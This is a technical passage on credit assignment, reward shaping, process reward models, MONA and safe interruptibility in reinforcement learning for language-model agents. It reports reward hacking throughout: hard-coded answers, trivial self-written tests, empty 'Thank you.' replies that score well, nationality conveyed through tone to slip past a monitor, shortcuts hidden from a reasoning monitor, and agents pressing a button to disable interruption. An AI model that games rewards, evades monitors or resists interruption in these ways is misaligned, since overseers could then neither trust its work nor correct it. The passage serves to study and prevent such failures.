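The first term is GRPO's comparison of whole runs, and the second compares actions taken from the same state. Feng and colleagues set the weight ω to 1. If ten runs reached the state before the fourth step and split evenly between storing answers and the alternative, the average returns would be about 0.7 and 0.5 respectively, though ten runs give only a rough estimate. Comparing actions needs no extra runs, but it requires states to recur, as over 65% did in one of their experiments.

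### What finer credit does to the exploit

All five methods estimate the same credit, +0.1, and crediting the whole response also gives +0.1 with enough data. These approaches differ in how noisy their estimates are. Suppose one parameter, the log-odds of storing answers, controls the fourth step. Each response then contributes half of the step's credit to that parameter's gradient, with a plus sign if the model stored answers and a minus sign otherwise. The average contribution is 0.05 in every row below. The last column gives the number of responses needed to bring the typical error of that average down to 0.025, half the average itself.

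| Credit for the fourth step | Standard deviation per response | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|
| The reward | 0.38 | 236 |
| The reward minus 0.6 | 0.24 | 92 |
| Monte Carlo values, K = 9 | 0.11 | 21 |
| Exact values | 0 | 1 |

Crediting the whole response with the reward minus 0.6 gives the fourth step credit of the wrong sign in 40% of responses. These are the responses where stored answers fail (15%) or a general solution passes (25%). With exact values, the general solution gets negative credit even when it passes. The Monte Carlo row understates the sampling required, because each of its 21 responses needs 18 extra continuations for this step alone.

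Finer credit can also reinforce the exploit more strongly. The average push is the same in all four rows, but whole-response credit adds random pushes to the nine irrelevant steps. If each of those steps is also an even choice between two options, the exploit's average push is about 18% of the typical length of an update from eight responses. With exact values, it is the whole update. If training rescales every update to the same length, exact values therefore push the exploit more than five times as strongly as whole-response credit does. As training continues, the proxy return rises from 0.6 towards 0.7 while the share of general solutions falls from half towards zero.

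Kazemnejad and colleagues found a similar concentration in real training. Many steps had an advantage of zero, so *VinePPO* left them out of the update. It reached higher accuracy than PPO for the same KL divergence from the starting model. They say the method optimises a given reward instead of designing a new one. The credit a step receives measures how much it changes the chance of reward, which can differ from how good the step is. In one of their examples, two routine lines of algebra received −0.3 and +0.4, although neither contained a mistake or an insight.

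The same concentration of credit helps when the proxy is right or when the learner is still far from any competent policy, like the wandering agent in Absent Supervisor. The GiGPO experiments described later test how far this holds under misspecified rewards.

### Gains on correctly specified tasks

Kazemnejad and colleagues compared *VinePPO* with PPO on school and competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. They used the settings tuned for PPO in both methods and changed only the advantage estimate. Both methods trained on 64 responses per question. On the harder problems, *VinePPO* matched PPO's best accuracy in a ninth of the update steps and a third of the time for a model with 1.1 billion parameters. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it needed 2.8 times fewer steps and 1.5 times less time. It was faster overall even though each step took up to five times as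 long for the smaller model and up to twice as long for the larger.

Feng and colleagues tested GiGPO on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. They averaged three training runs with groups of eight. These are the success rates for GRPO and for GiGPO without division by the standard deviation:

| Model and task | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, ALFWorld | 72.8% | 86.1% |
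| 1.5 billion parameters, WebShop | 56.8% | 67.4% |
| 7 billion parameters, ALFWorld | 77.6% | 90.2% |
| 7 billion parameters, WebShop | 66.1% | 75.2% |

The step-level calculation added about half a second to a six-minute training iteration. Removing either of the two terms lowered success markedly. These results are good evidence that coarse credit limited the agents' performance, but they come from tasks where earning more proxy reward also meant doing more of what the designers wanted.

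The range of methods has grown quickly. Of the 56 papers that Zhang counts as proposing a core method, 21 concern reasoning, 31 concern agents at least in part, and 4 concern several agents working together. Some methods remove one turn and estimate how the outcome would have changed. Others divide the reward among steps using Shapley values, a rule from game theory that averages each step's contribution over all possible orders of the steps. Zhang also counts process reward models as credit assignment, although these separately trained scorers can introduce their own errors. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, find that nearly all methods for language models rely on Monte Carlo returns and that few use learned predictions to update other predictions. *TPPO* (2026) returns to learned value functions, aiming to improve credit assignment without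 extra supervision or sampling.

### How practical estimators change what is learned

The argument that credit assignment keeps the objective depends on unbiased estimates, and value networks can be badly wrong. Kazemnejad and colleagues measured the true value of each reasoning step with 256 continuations. The PPO value network's predictions came within 0.05 of it at most 65% of the time. When used to pick the best of five possible next steps, the network did little better than chance for most of training, even though it looked well trained by a standard measure of fit.

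The effect of such errors in the value network V on the gradient depends on λ. Kazemnejad and colleagues used λ = 1, so the network was only a baseline and its errors added noise without biasing the gradient. With a smaller λ, the same errors would have changed the gradient's average direction. Schulman and colleagues warn that such bias can lead training to a poor solution even with unlimited data. An error in V could favour or penalise an exploit, and the designer would have no reason to expect either.

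GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the objective in a more predictable way. Let p be the model's pass rate on a prompt. Without the division, the expected update follows the gradient of p. With the division and large groups, it follows that gradient divided by √(p(1 − p)), which is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. GRPO therefore raises the average of 2 arcsin √p over prompts instead of the average pass rate, and the two averages can rank models differently. For example, a model that passes two prompts 50% and 90% of the time has a higher average pass rate than one that passes them 40% and 99% of the time (70% against 69.5%), but a lower average of 2 arcsin √p (2.03 against 2.16).

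On any single prompt, both measures rise with p, so the division cannot make an honest solution outrank an exploit that passes more often. It does change how training weighs gains on one prompt against losses on another. Its effect on rare exploits also depends on which responses the model samples. Feng and colleagues found that GiGPO did better without the division on some of the harder tasks. With the larger model, success at placing two objects was 85.2% without it and 79.2% with it, but results varied by about seven points between runs.

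GiGPO's step-level term departs from the derivation in two further ways. In one of Feng and colleagues' illustrations, an agent opens the wrong item in a shop, goes back to the results page, opens the right item and succeeds. Both clicks lead to the same final reward, and the second gets more credit only because discounting reduces the return of the first. The term therefore adds a preference for speed, which would favour an exploit quicker than the intended behaviour even if both earn the same reward. Going back to the results page also adds a second entry to the group with which GiGPO compares the first click. The baseline then depends partly on the action being evaluated, which violates an assumption of the proof.

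*The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that GiGPO also needs a rule for deciding when two states are the same. If the rule is too strict, few states match and the method falls back to GRPO, and if it is too loose, the method credits an action for a difference between the situations. According to Zhang, hindsight estimates from a prompted language model need checking against real reruns from the same state, because knowing the outcome does not by itself separate luck from an action's contribution.

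## Dense rewards: when shaping is harmless and when it adds an error

Reward shaping adds a new reward, unlike credit assignment, which divides up one the agent already receives. If an agent almost never reaches its goal, the designer can reward it for signs of progress. The agent then has a dense reward, which arrives at many steps instead of only at the end. But its objective is now the sum of the original and added rewards, and the best policy for that sum may be bad at the original task.

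In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm tried to teach an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. Klassen (2016) recounts in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that the agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar case, a soccer robot whose natural reward was for scoring goals. The proposed shaping added a reward for getting the ball, and the reward for touching it repeatedly outweighed the reward for scoring.

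Klassen reduces the bicycle problem to four positions in a row, followed by a goal. The agent loses 1 point for each move between positions, in either direction, and earns 100 for the final move into the goal. Riding straight from the first position to the goal therefore earns 97. A bonus of 3 for each forward move between positions raises this to 106, but the agent can then also earn 2 − 1 = 1 point by riding one position forward and one back, and it can repeat this indefinitely. With no discount and no time limit, it does best by putting off the goal.

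The fix is to subtract the bonus for each backward move as well as adding it for each forward one. Going forward and back then earns 2 − 4 = −2 points, the same as before shaping. The direct route still earns 106, which is 9 more than without shaping, and every other route from the first position to the goal also gains 9.

### Why a difference of potentials is harmless

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a theorem. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number for each state that represents roughly how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

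F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding F does not change which policies are best, whatever the potential. In the bicycle example, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal's potential is also 9.

To prove it, add up the discounted shaping rewards over a run of T steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all of them cancel. If the run ends in a terminal state, the designer sets the potential there to zero, and the term γᵀΦ(s_T) disappears. If the run never ends, the term shrinks to zero as T grows, provided that γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent has no influence over where it starts. For every policy π, therefore,

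J_R+F(π) = J_R(π) − E[Φ(s₀)]

All policies lose the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

Starting the same sum from a later state s shows that shaping lowers both Q(s, a) and V(s) by Φ(s). Shaping therefore leaves the advantage unchanged, and with it the expected policy gradient. In this respect a potential is much like the baseline in the previous section. If Φ equals the current policy's value function V, the shaped reward is r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is the temporal-difference credit δ.

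Shaping can still speed up learning, because an agent has to estimate values from limited data. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial Q estimates include the potential. A good potential is therefore a good first guess at the value of each state. In Klassen's example, an agent crosses a grid, loses 1 point per step and moves in the intended direction about 80% of the time. The distance to the goal divided by 0.8 is a reasonable estimate of the steps remaining, and the potential is minus that number. If the guess were perfect, the best policy would have a value of zero everywhere under the shaped reward, and the agent could find the best action by looking one step ahead.

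In practice, the gain in speed may be small. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared this form of shaping with ordinary bonuses on a humanoid robot and found only a marginal gain in speed, but the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to their scale. The theorem may explain this. Ten times a potential is still a potential, so a badly chosen scale may slow learning but will not change which policy is best, whereas an ordinary bonus that is ten times too large can outweigh the original reward and change which policy is best.

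By the theorem's converse, if F is not a difference of potentials, there is some environment and base reward for which adding F changes which policies are best. For example, suppose there is no discount and the shaping rewards around some loop of states add up to more than zero. If the base reward is small enough, the best policy is then to keep going round the loop.

This claim is about what a designer can guarantee without knowing the environment. Many other bonuses do no harm in a particular case. If the bicycle's bonus were 0.5 instead of 3, going forward and back would still lose 1.5 points, and riding to the goal would still be best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the reward transformations that preserve the best policies in a given task. Researchers have also put exploration bonuses, which reward the agent for novelty, into potential-based form.

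### Replacing the arrow bonus in Boat Race

Leike and colleagues observe that the fault in Boat Race can be understood as a failure to use potential-shaped reward. When the boat steps off an arrow tile and back onto it, it receives an arrow bonus of 3 points for a loop that ends where it began. An undiscounted difference of potentials would add up to zero over that loop. The slides from Brown University use the same test, that shaping must add up to zero around every cycle.

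If the designer replaces the arrow bonus with a potential on the boat's position, stepping forward and back earns nothing to offset the step penalty, so the exploit is gone. But a lap also ends where it started, so it earns nothing either. Over 100 steps, sailing laps, stepping back and forth, and pushing against a wall all score −100, apart from a small difference that depends on where the boat finishes. Adding the potential while keeping the arrow bonus would achieve even less, because laps and the exploit would still score the same.

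A base reward has to define the aim. It could give 10 points for crossing a finishing line clockwise and −10 for crossing it anticlockwise, with the usual penalty of 1 per step. In 100 steps, a boat that starts at the line can complete 12 laps and earn 120 − 100 = 20 points, while one that steps back and forth earns −100. This reward ranks the two policies correctly, but it is sparse because a boat moving at random will rarely complete a lap.

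A potential can now help by giving the boat useful feedback on each step. If we number the eight cells from 0 to 7, clockwise from the line, and give cell k a potential of 1.25k, each clockwise move up to cell 7 earns 1.25 points. The move from cell 7 to cell 0 loses 8.75 in potential and earns the 10 points for crossing the line, so its total is also 1.25. After the 1-point step penalty, every clockwise move earns 0.25 and every anticlockwise move loses 2.25. Going forward and back still loses 2 points, as it does under the base reward alone.

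A boat that sails clockwise for 100 steps collects 25 points under the shaped reward, 5 more than under the base reward, because it finishes halfway round the track in a cell with a potential of 5. To meet the theorem's condition on the final state, the last step has to subtract those 5 points.

Boat Race shows how much it matters whether the accumulated reward is subtracted at the end of an episode. Its hidden true return counts net clockwise moves. If the state included a running total of those moves, the true reward would be a difference of potentials, with the total as the potential. But the boat keeps its points at the end, so the total is an objective in its own right. If the last step subtracted them, a perfect race would earn the same return as no progress at all.

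By the theorem, then, this kind of shaping adds no new errors, but any errors already in the base reward remain. In Absent Supervisor, a potential that averages 10 at the start would lower the proxy return of the exploit from 44 to 34 and that of the safe policy from 41 to 31, so the agent would still prefer the shortcut when unsupervised. The potential could affect how soon the agent finds the shortcut, since the theorem doesn't cover the order in which a learner discovers policies. A potential that is higher in the cells along the shortcut would probably make the harm happen sooner.

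### Process reward models

A process reward model scores each step of a language model's solution, so that training can reward good reasoning before the final answer arrives. Lightman and colleagues trained one on a large scale by having people label individual steps of mathematical solutions, producing the PRM800K dataset. Other researchers have reduced labeling costs by sampling continuations from a step and using the results as its label, much as *VinePPO* estimates values, according to a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues. The survey also cites evidence that these labels are often worse than human ones, and that filtering steps by agreement between the two methods improves them.

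In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) built a process reward model by replacing the last layer of the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with one that outputs a score, then training it on PRM800K to classify steps as correct or incorrect. It did well on the usual tests. Using it to pick the best of 1,024 answers from another model raised accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 42.4% for a single answer to 62.6%, while a majority vote reached 57.4%. It also achieved the best score to date on a test of finding the first mistake in a solution.

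Using step scores to train a model is riskier than using them to pick among finished answers. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes the standard way to turn step scores into rewards. The last token of each step receives the step's score, all other tokens receive zero, and the policy maximises the expected sum. Any extra step with a positive score then raises the return, even if it contributes nothing to the solution. A model that restates the question ten times can collect ten scores, much as the soccer robot collected a reward every time it touched the ball.

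Training also makes the scores less reliable. Pan and colleagues explain that the policy gradually moves towards text unlike the reward model's training data, where the reward model has to extrapolate. Even a small change of wording creates a state that was probably not in that data. The update reinforces any text that happens to score too high, so the policy can learn to exploit errors without a deliberate search for them.

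One way to avoid rewarding padding is to use the process reward model's score as a potential. The language model would then receive the change in score from one step to the next, so a tenth restatement that scored the same as the ninth would earn nothing. With a potential of zero at the end and a separate reward for the correct answer, even a poor process reward model could not change the ranking of policies. But it also could not define the objective, so this approach needs a checker for the final answer. Cheng and colleagues wanted to train mainly on problems without known answers, so the process scores had to serve as the objective.

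### Summing the scores or taking the lowest

The PURE method values a solution by its lowest step reward instead of the sum of its step rewards. The intuition is that one mistake is enough to spoil a proof. Researchers already used the minimum to choose between finished answers, so the change also makes training consistent with how answers are chosen.

Let r₁, …, r_n be the scores and w the step with the lowest score. Under the usual sum, with no discount, the credit for step t is the total of the scores from t onwards. Under PURE, each step up to and including w receives the lowest score as its credit, and each step after w receives zero. Consider a four-step solution with a mistake in the third step:

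| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the question | 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.5 |
| 2. Outlines a method | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| 3. Makes a mistake in the algebra | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| 4. Draws a wrong answer from it | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

Ignoring baselines, the sum makes the first two steps more likely and the last two less likely, so the model learns to keep the preamble and drop the attempt at a solution. The minimum makes everything that led up to the mistake less likely. Cheng and colleagues show the same pattern in a real response with three steps of preamble and six of solution.

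PURE can be implemented by changing only the scores. It multiplies each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), where T is a small constant and the weights add up to 1, so the lowest scores get the most weight. With T = 0.1, the value Cheng and colleagues used, the four scores in the example become approximately 0, 0, −0.48 and −0.01. Their sum is close to the minimum of the original scores.

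Cheng and colleagues call this a form of credit assignment, but unlike the methods in the previous section it changes the objective. The effect is clearer when we compare whole responses:

| Response | Scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble and a flawed solution | 0.9, 0.9, −0.5, −0.2 | 1.1 | −0.5 |
| Preamble and a correct solution | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Ten steps of preamble, no solution | 0.9 each | 9.0 | 0.9 |
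| A single pleasantry | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Summing the step scores ranks ten steps of preamble far above a correct solution. Taking the minimum removes the reward for length, but it still ranks the correct solution below both responses that attempt nothing, because every extra step can lower the score. If the process reward model gives an empty pleasantry a high score, the minimum favors it more than the sum did.

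PURE's credit formula can also give a worse step more credit than a better one when all the scores are positive. Suppose the first two steps score 0.9 and 0.7. If the third and final step scores 0.8, it comes after the worst step and receives zero credit. If it scores 0.6 instead, it becomes the worst step and receives 0.6, although it lowers the minimum that PURE is meant to raise. The formula gives the right order when mistakes have negative scores, as they do in the first table.

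The training results are consistent with this explanation. Cheng and colleagues trained on about 8,000 mathematics problems, sampling eight responses to each. With summed scores, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model's average over five mathematics tests had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. With the minimum score, training stayed stable for over 200 steps and the average reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% from a reward for correct final answers alone. The minimum also took about 30% as many steps as the final-answer reward to reach the same accuracy on one of the tests.

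The exploit came later, at step 270, when the process reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to write either nothing or irrelevant responses such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." A process reward model of this kind processes text from left to right, so its score for a step can't depend on whether anything follows. Cheng and colleagues saw reward hacking in every run that relied on process scores alone. The 49.3% comes from the best checkpoint they saved, so it doesn't reflect the later decline.

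They also found an exploit caused by the choice of baseline. In one version, they subtracted the average score per step from every step of a response. If that average is 0.1 and two responses each total 0.6 before the subtraction, a one-step response ends up with 0.5 and a ten-step response ends up with −0.4. The model learned to write its whole answer as one extremely long step, which left the process reward model with nothing to check step by step. The earlier proof that baselines are harmless does not cover this case, because the total subtracted depends on how many steps the model goes on to write.

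In one run, Cheng and colleagues supplied correct answers to about 800 of the 8,000 problems and rewarded the model for matching them, in addition to using the process scores. Training with the minimum remained stable, and average accuracy across the five tests rose to 53.3%. Nearly all of the improvement over process scores alone came from AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%. Accuracy increased on two of the other four tests and fell on the other two. Two other models also did best with the combined reward, scoring 2 to 3 points higher than with process scores alone. Training with the sum collapsed at step 25 with or without the correct answers.

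Even the combined reward can fail if the process scores carry too much weight. When Cheng and colleagues doubled them for another model, Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed at step 365. Four steps earlier, long, highly repetitive responses had begun to end in correct answers, so the answer checker rewarded them. Giving such responses 0 instead of 1 helped little, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the repetition detector missed.

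### Counting passed tests

For agents that write and run software, a designer can get partial credit from tests instead of a learned model. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, did this for a 122-billion-parameter model that operates a computer through typed commands. Each training task came with a set of automatic checks. When the reward was 1 for passing every check and 0 otherwise, most attempts at hard tasks scored zero, even if the agent had done much of the work. They replaced it with

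reward = number of checks passed / 20

The agent receives this reward once, at the end. It is dense in the sense that it distinguishes many degrees of success, and a value network has to assign credit to individual steps. The divisor is the same for every task, so passing half the checks earns 0.5 on a task with 20 checks but 0.1 on a task with 4. Yang, Shi and colleagues wanted harder tasks, which tend to have more checks, to carry more weight.

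The count is a new base reward, since the agent keeps its points at the end. A complete solution to any one task still scores higher than every partial one, so a perfect search would solve every task that the checks define correctly. But among imperfect policies, one that solves the task less often can score higher. Suppose a task has ten checks. One policy always passes nine and never finishes, while another finishes half the time and passes six otherwise. The first averages 0.45 and the second 0.40, so training favors the policy that never solves the task. Weighting by the number of checks can cause similar reversals between tasks. The median task has 4 checks and the largest about 35, so solving the largest is worth almost nine times as much as solving the median one.

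The count also gives the agent a reason to keep working. Extra turns carry no penalty, and one more passed check adds 0.05 whether it takes two turns or fifty. Unlike the bicycle's bonus, the count cannot reward the same progress twice, so the total has a limit. Yang, Shi and colleagues nevertheless saw the number of turns grow uncontrollably when they trained a smaller, 27-billion-parameter model. They tried several adjustments for length, but an additive length penalty led to growth beyond 50 turns.

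The plain count worked better for the larger model. Its average attempt grew from 10.4 turns to about 20.7 and then levelled off, while its performance on separate test tasks kept improving. It solved 64.0% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, up from 49.4% before reinforcement learning. An earlier run with the all-or-nothing reward reached 47.2%, but it began from a weaker model and used different tasks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward.

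In the final evaluation, the trained model averaged 94.4 turns, compared with 31.5 before reinforcement learning, and some of the extra work was probably wasted. On six tasks that it failed, it used between 164 and 473 turns before running out of time. Turn counts alone are not enough to identify the cause. In another run, average turns rose from 22 to 30 when a fault in how the agent summarised its history made it repeat finished work. A length penalty would not have fixed that fault.

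The count rewards whatever the checks accept, so its safety depends on their quality. Yang, Shi and colleagues used another language model to reject tasks with leaked tests, easy shortcuts or weak checks. The checks still ran inside the environment that the agent controlled, with no way to detect tampering.

### A penalty on written reasoning

A penalty can create the same kind of error as a bonus. Suppose a designer wants to discourage shortcuts and penalises a language model whenever it mentions one in the reasoning it writes before answering. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts or by taking them without mentioning them.

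Suppose honest work earns 0.6 on average, a shortcut earns 0.9, and a penalty of 0.5 applies only to open shortcuts. An open shortcut now earns 0.4, less than honest work, but a silent one still earns 0.9. The silent shortcut, which tied with the open one before the penalty, is now the best policy, and the designer has lost the easiest way to notice it.

A potential-based version of the penalty would have given back the 0.5 by the end of the response, so honest work and the shortcut would still have tied. The model would have had no incentive to hide its shortcuts or to stop taking them. Making honest work score higher would require changing the base reward, for example by adding a checker that catches the shortcut in the finished work.

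This exploit requires a model that can take a shortcut without writing about it. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of the documents Google published with the model of that name, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the model's reasoning is readable by default. When the model has a motive to evade a monitor that reads its reasoning, it can often do so, although this lowers its performance on hard tasks.

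## Credit-assignment choices that remove an incentive

Unbiased credit assignment preserves the objective because it gives every action credit for everything it leads to. A designer can deliberately withhold some of that credit. Suppose an exploit takes two steps, one to set it up and one to collect the reward. If the set-up gets no credit for the reward from the second step, that reward will not reinforce the set-up. This is the strongest case for using credit assignment to address a wrong objective.

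### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an undesired strategy earns a high return only through a combination of two or more steps. For example, an agent might write tests for a program, then write the program and receive a reward for passing its own tests. Making the tests easy increases its reward only at the second step.

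Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action aᵢ in state sᵢ to maximise

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[ Σ_{j>i} γ^(j−i) r(sⱼ, aⱼ) ]

MONA chooses it to maximise

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The sum over later rewards has gone. With a policy-gradient algorithm, training works as follows:

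1. The agent runs a whole episode as usual.
2. The algorithm cuts the episode into single steps.
3. It adds the overseer's approval to the reward for each step, unless the reward already includes it.
4. It updates the policy as if each step were a complete episode.

Suppose writing easy tests and writing thorough tests both earn a reward of 0.09, and the agent's program then passes all of the easy tests but only 60% of the thorough ones. Ordinary training credits writing the tests with 1.09 if they are easy and 0.69 if they are thorough. MONA credits it with 0.09 in both cases, so the agent has no incentive to prefer easy tests.

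The approval serves the same role as the value network in temporal-difference credit assignment. A value network learns from the proxy rewards that the agent collects, so the reward from an exploit gradually raises the estimated value of the states that lead to it. MONA's overseer estimates value independently of those rewards, so an exploit's reward doesn't raise the approval for earlier steps. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent can gain by influencing the current state, reward and approval, but not later ones. It can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

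### Three experiments

Two of the experiments used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks. In both, MONA and ordinary training received the same rewards, so they differed only in whether the first step was credited with the second step's reward.

In the programming task, the model wrote ten tests and then a solution. Another model graded the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. This grade counted a tenth as much as the reward for the solution, which was the fraction of the model's own tests that the solution passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers trained on 649 problems, with ten runs per method. They told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at such problems to show any improvement.

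After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was exploiting the reward heavily. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. Later it wrote programs that returned a constant. The MONA agent earned less proxy reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

The second task was to judge invented loan applications. The model first had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while income minus expenses predicted it 70% of the time. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore average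 at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

Over five runs per method, MONA scored close to 0.4 and ordinary training scored above 0.4, although both almost entirely avoided the monitor's penalty. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while MONA's barely changed.

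Camera Dropbox, the third experiment, takes place on a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. The true reward gives 1 point for the first box and takes away 1 for the second. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tabulates the released results for agents trained with PPO. Ordinary training led to the exploit 91.5% of the time and to the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

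MONA also worked when Farquhar and colleagues started from a policy that always used the exploit. The agent unlearned the exploit in about as many steps as it took to learn the intended behaviour from scratch, so MONA does more than keep the agent from discovering the exploit.

### What the approval contributes

Camera Dropbox is weaker evidence than the other two tasks about what happens when the designer has only a faulty reward, because the researchers computed the overseer's approval from the values of the best policy under the true reward.

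The approval in MONA adds information about the aim, and MONA's benefit depends on that information. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the value of the next state under the best policy for the task reward, MONA finds a policy that is optimal for that reward. If the task reward is misspecified, the exploit returns, even though credit still stops after one step.

Information alone did not prevent exploitation either, since the ordinary agents in both language tasks received the same first-step rewards and still exploited the task. In the loan task, the approval seems to have mattered little. The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the ordinary agent still conveyed nationality only through tone. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

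Approval must also not depend on what happens after the action. In another version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model finished each episode, and its result served as approval for the rewrite. The agent learned to influence the frozen model through tone, and the exploit returned under MONA. Asking a better-informed forecaster carries a similar risk. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality, expect a high reward and bid up the approval, without anyone telling the overseer why.

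The safest approval comes from the overseer's own prediction of whether an action would help, but such predictions are hard to automate. Heath trained simple classifiers to estimate the probabilities of intended and exploitative behaviour in Camera Dropbox, and used the difference as approval. The best run had no exploits but showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. It lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and the agent could barely push a box, so it had little opportunity to exploit the reward. The study is the main follow-up to MONA so far, but its comparison of ordinary training with MONA uses the original data, so no one has yet independently replicated the result at full scale.

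### What MONA costs and what it misses

An agent trained with MONA will usually earn less proxy reward, because it cannot learn from good results that the overseer didn't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a blunder and which MONA would probably not have learned. The method can still improve on an expert. If the expert's own values are used as approval and optimisation is perfect, the resulting policy earns at least as much proxy reward as the expert. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, for which they preferred better monitoring.

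MONA does not prevent an exploit that fits into one step. In the programming task, the agent could write thorough tests and then submit a program that recognises each test and returns the expected output. The second step earns the full reward by itself, so MONA reinforces it. In the earlier example of a model that stores answers at the fourth step of writing a program, MONA gives the same credit as ordinary training if the designer treats the whole response as one action. Dividing the response into smaller steps would help only if the overseer recognised stored answers when the model began to write them, and if passing the tests at the end no longer gave credit to that step.

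### The off-switch

The choice of learning algorithm can also stop a reward from influencing an earlier action. In the off-switch world described earlier, the direct route scores 42 if nothing stops the agent, but averages −29 once interruptions are counted. An agent that first presses the button to disable the interruption earns 38. The designers want it to take the direct route anyway. Leike and colleagues found that A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to press the button, while Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, did not.

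A2C is an on-policy method, which learns how good its actions are given what it actually does next. Q-learning is off-policy, so it can learn about the best behaviour while the agent does something else. The simplest comparison is between Q-learning and an on-policy method called Sarsa. Both move their estimate of Q(s, a) towards a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′)
- Sarsa: r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

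Suppose the agent is on the interruption tile and tries to move left, towards the goal. The interruption replaces "left" with "up", which leaves the agent where it is. Rainbow records "up" and learns that going up is useless there. Its estimate for "left" comes only from the times the agent really moved left, so the interruptions don't lower it. Rainbow's target uses the highest action value, which is the one for "left", so the tile looks as valuable as it would without interruptions. Rainbow therefore values the direct route at 42 and the other route at 38, and takes the direct route. A2C averages the returns that followed, including those from interrupted episodes, so it values the direct route at −29 and the other route at 38.

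This works only if the algorithm stores the action that the agent carried out instead of the one it proposed. Leike and colleagues had to change Rainbow's code to do this. Otherwise, the failed attempts to go left would have lowered the estimate for "left".

Orseau and Armstrong (2016) had predicted the difference in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. They call a learner safely interruptible if it comes to act as though it will never be interrupted again, despite interruptions during training. They prove that Q-learning has this property in a finite world where every state stays reachable and the agent keeps trying every action. The chance that a request to interrupt succeeds must start below 1 and rise towards it gradually, so that the agent can keep exploring.

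Orseau and Armstrong's counterexample for Sarsa has two states and a discount of 0.5. One policy earns 0.9 at every step, for a return of 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8. Another earns 1 at every step without interruptions, for a return of 2, but passes through a state where an interruption can force an action worth 0. If that happens at least half the time, the second policy's return is at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns to avoid the state. A small change to the update fixes this by replacing the forced action with one drawn from the agent's own policy. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that adjust a policy directly, such as GRPO, can be fixed as easily. Without a correction, GRPO would also score the interrupted runs as failures and favour the button.

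A good result here does not prove that an agent is indifferent to interruptions. When Çağatan and Zhao tested language models in this world without training them, Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged a true return of 41.3 and an observed return of −1.6. It had misidentified the interruption tile as an item to collect and moved straight onto it.

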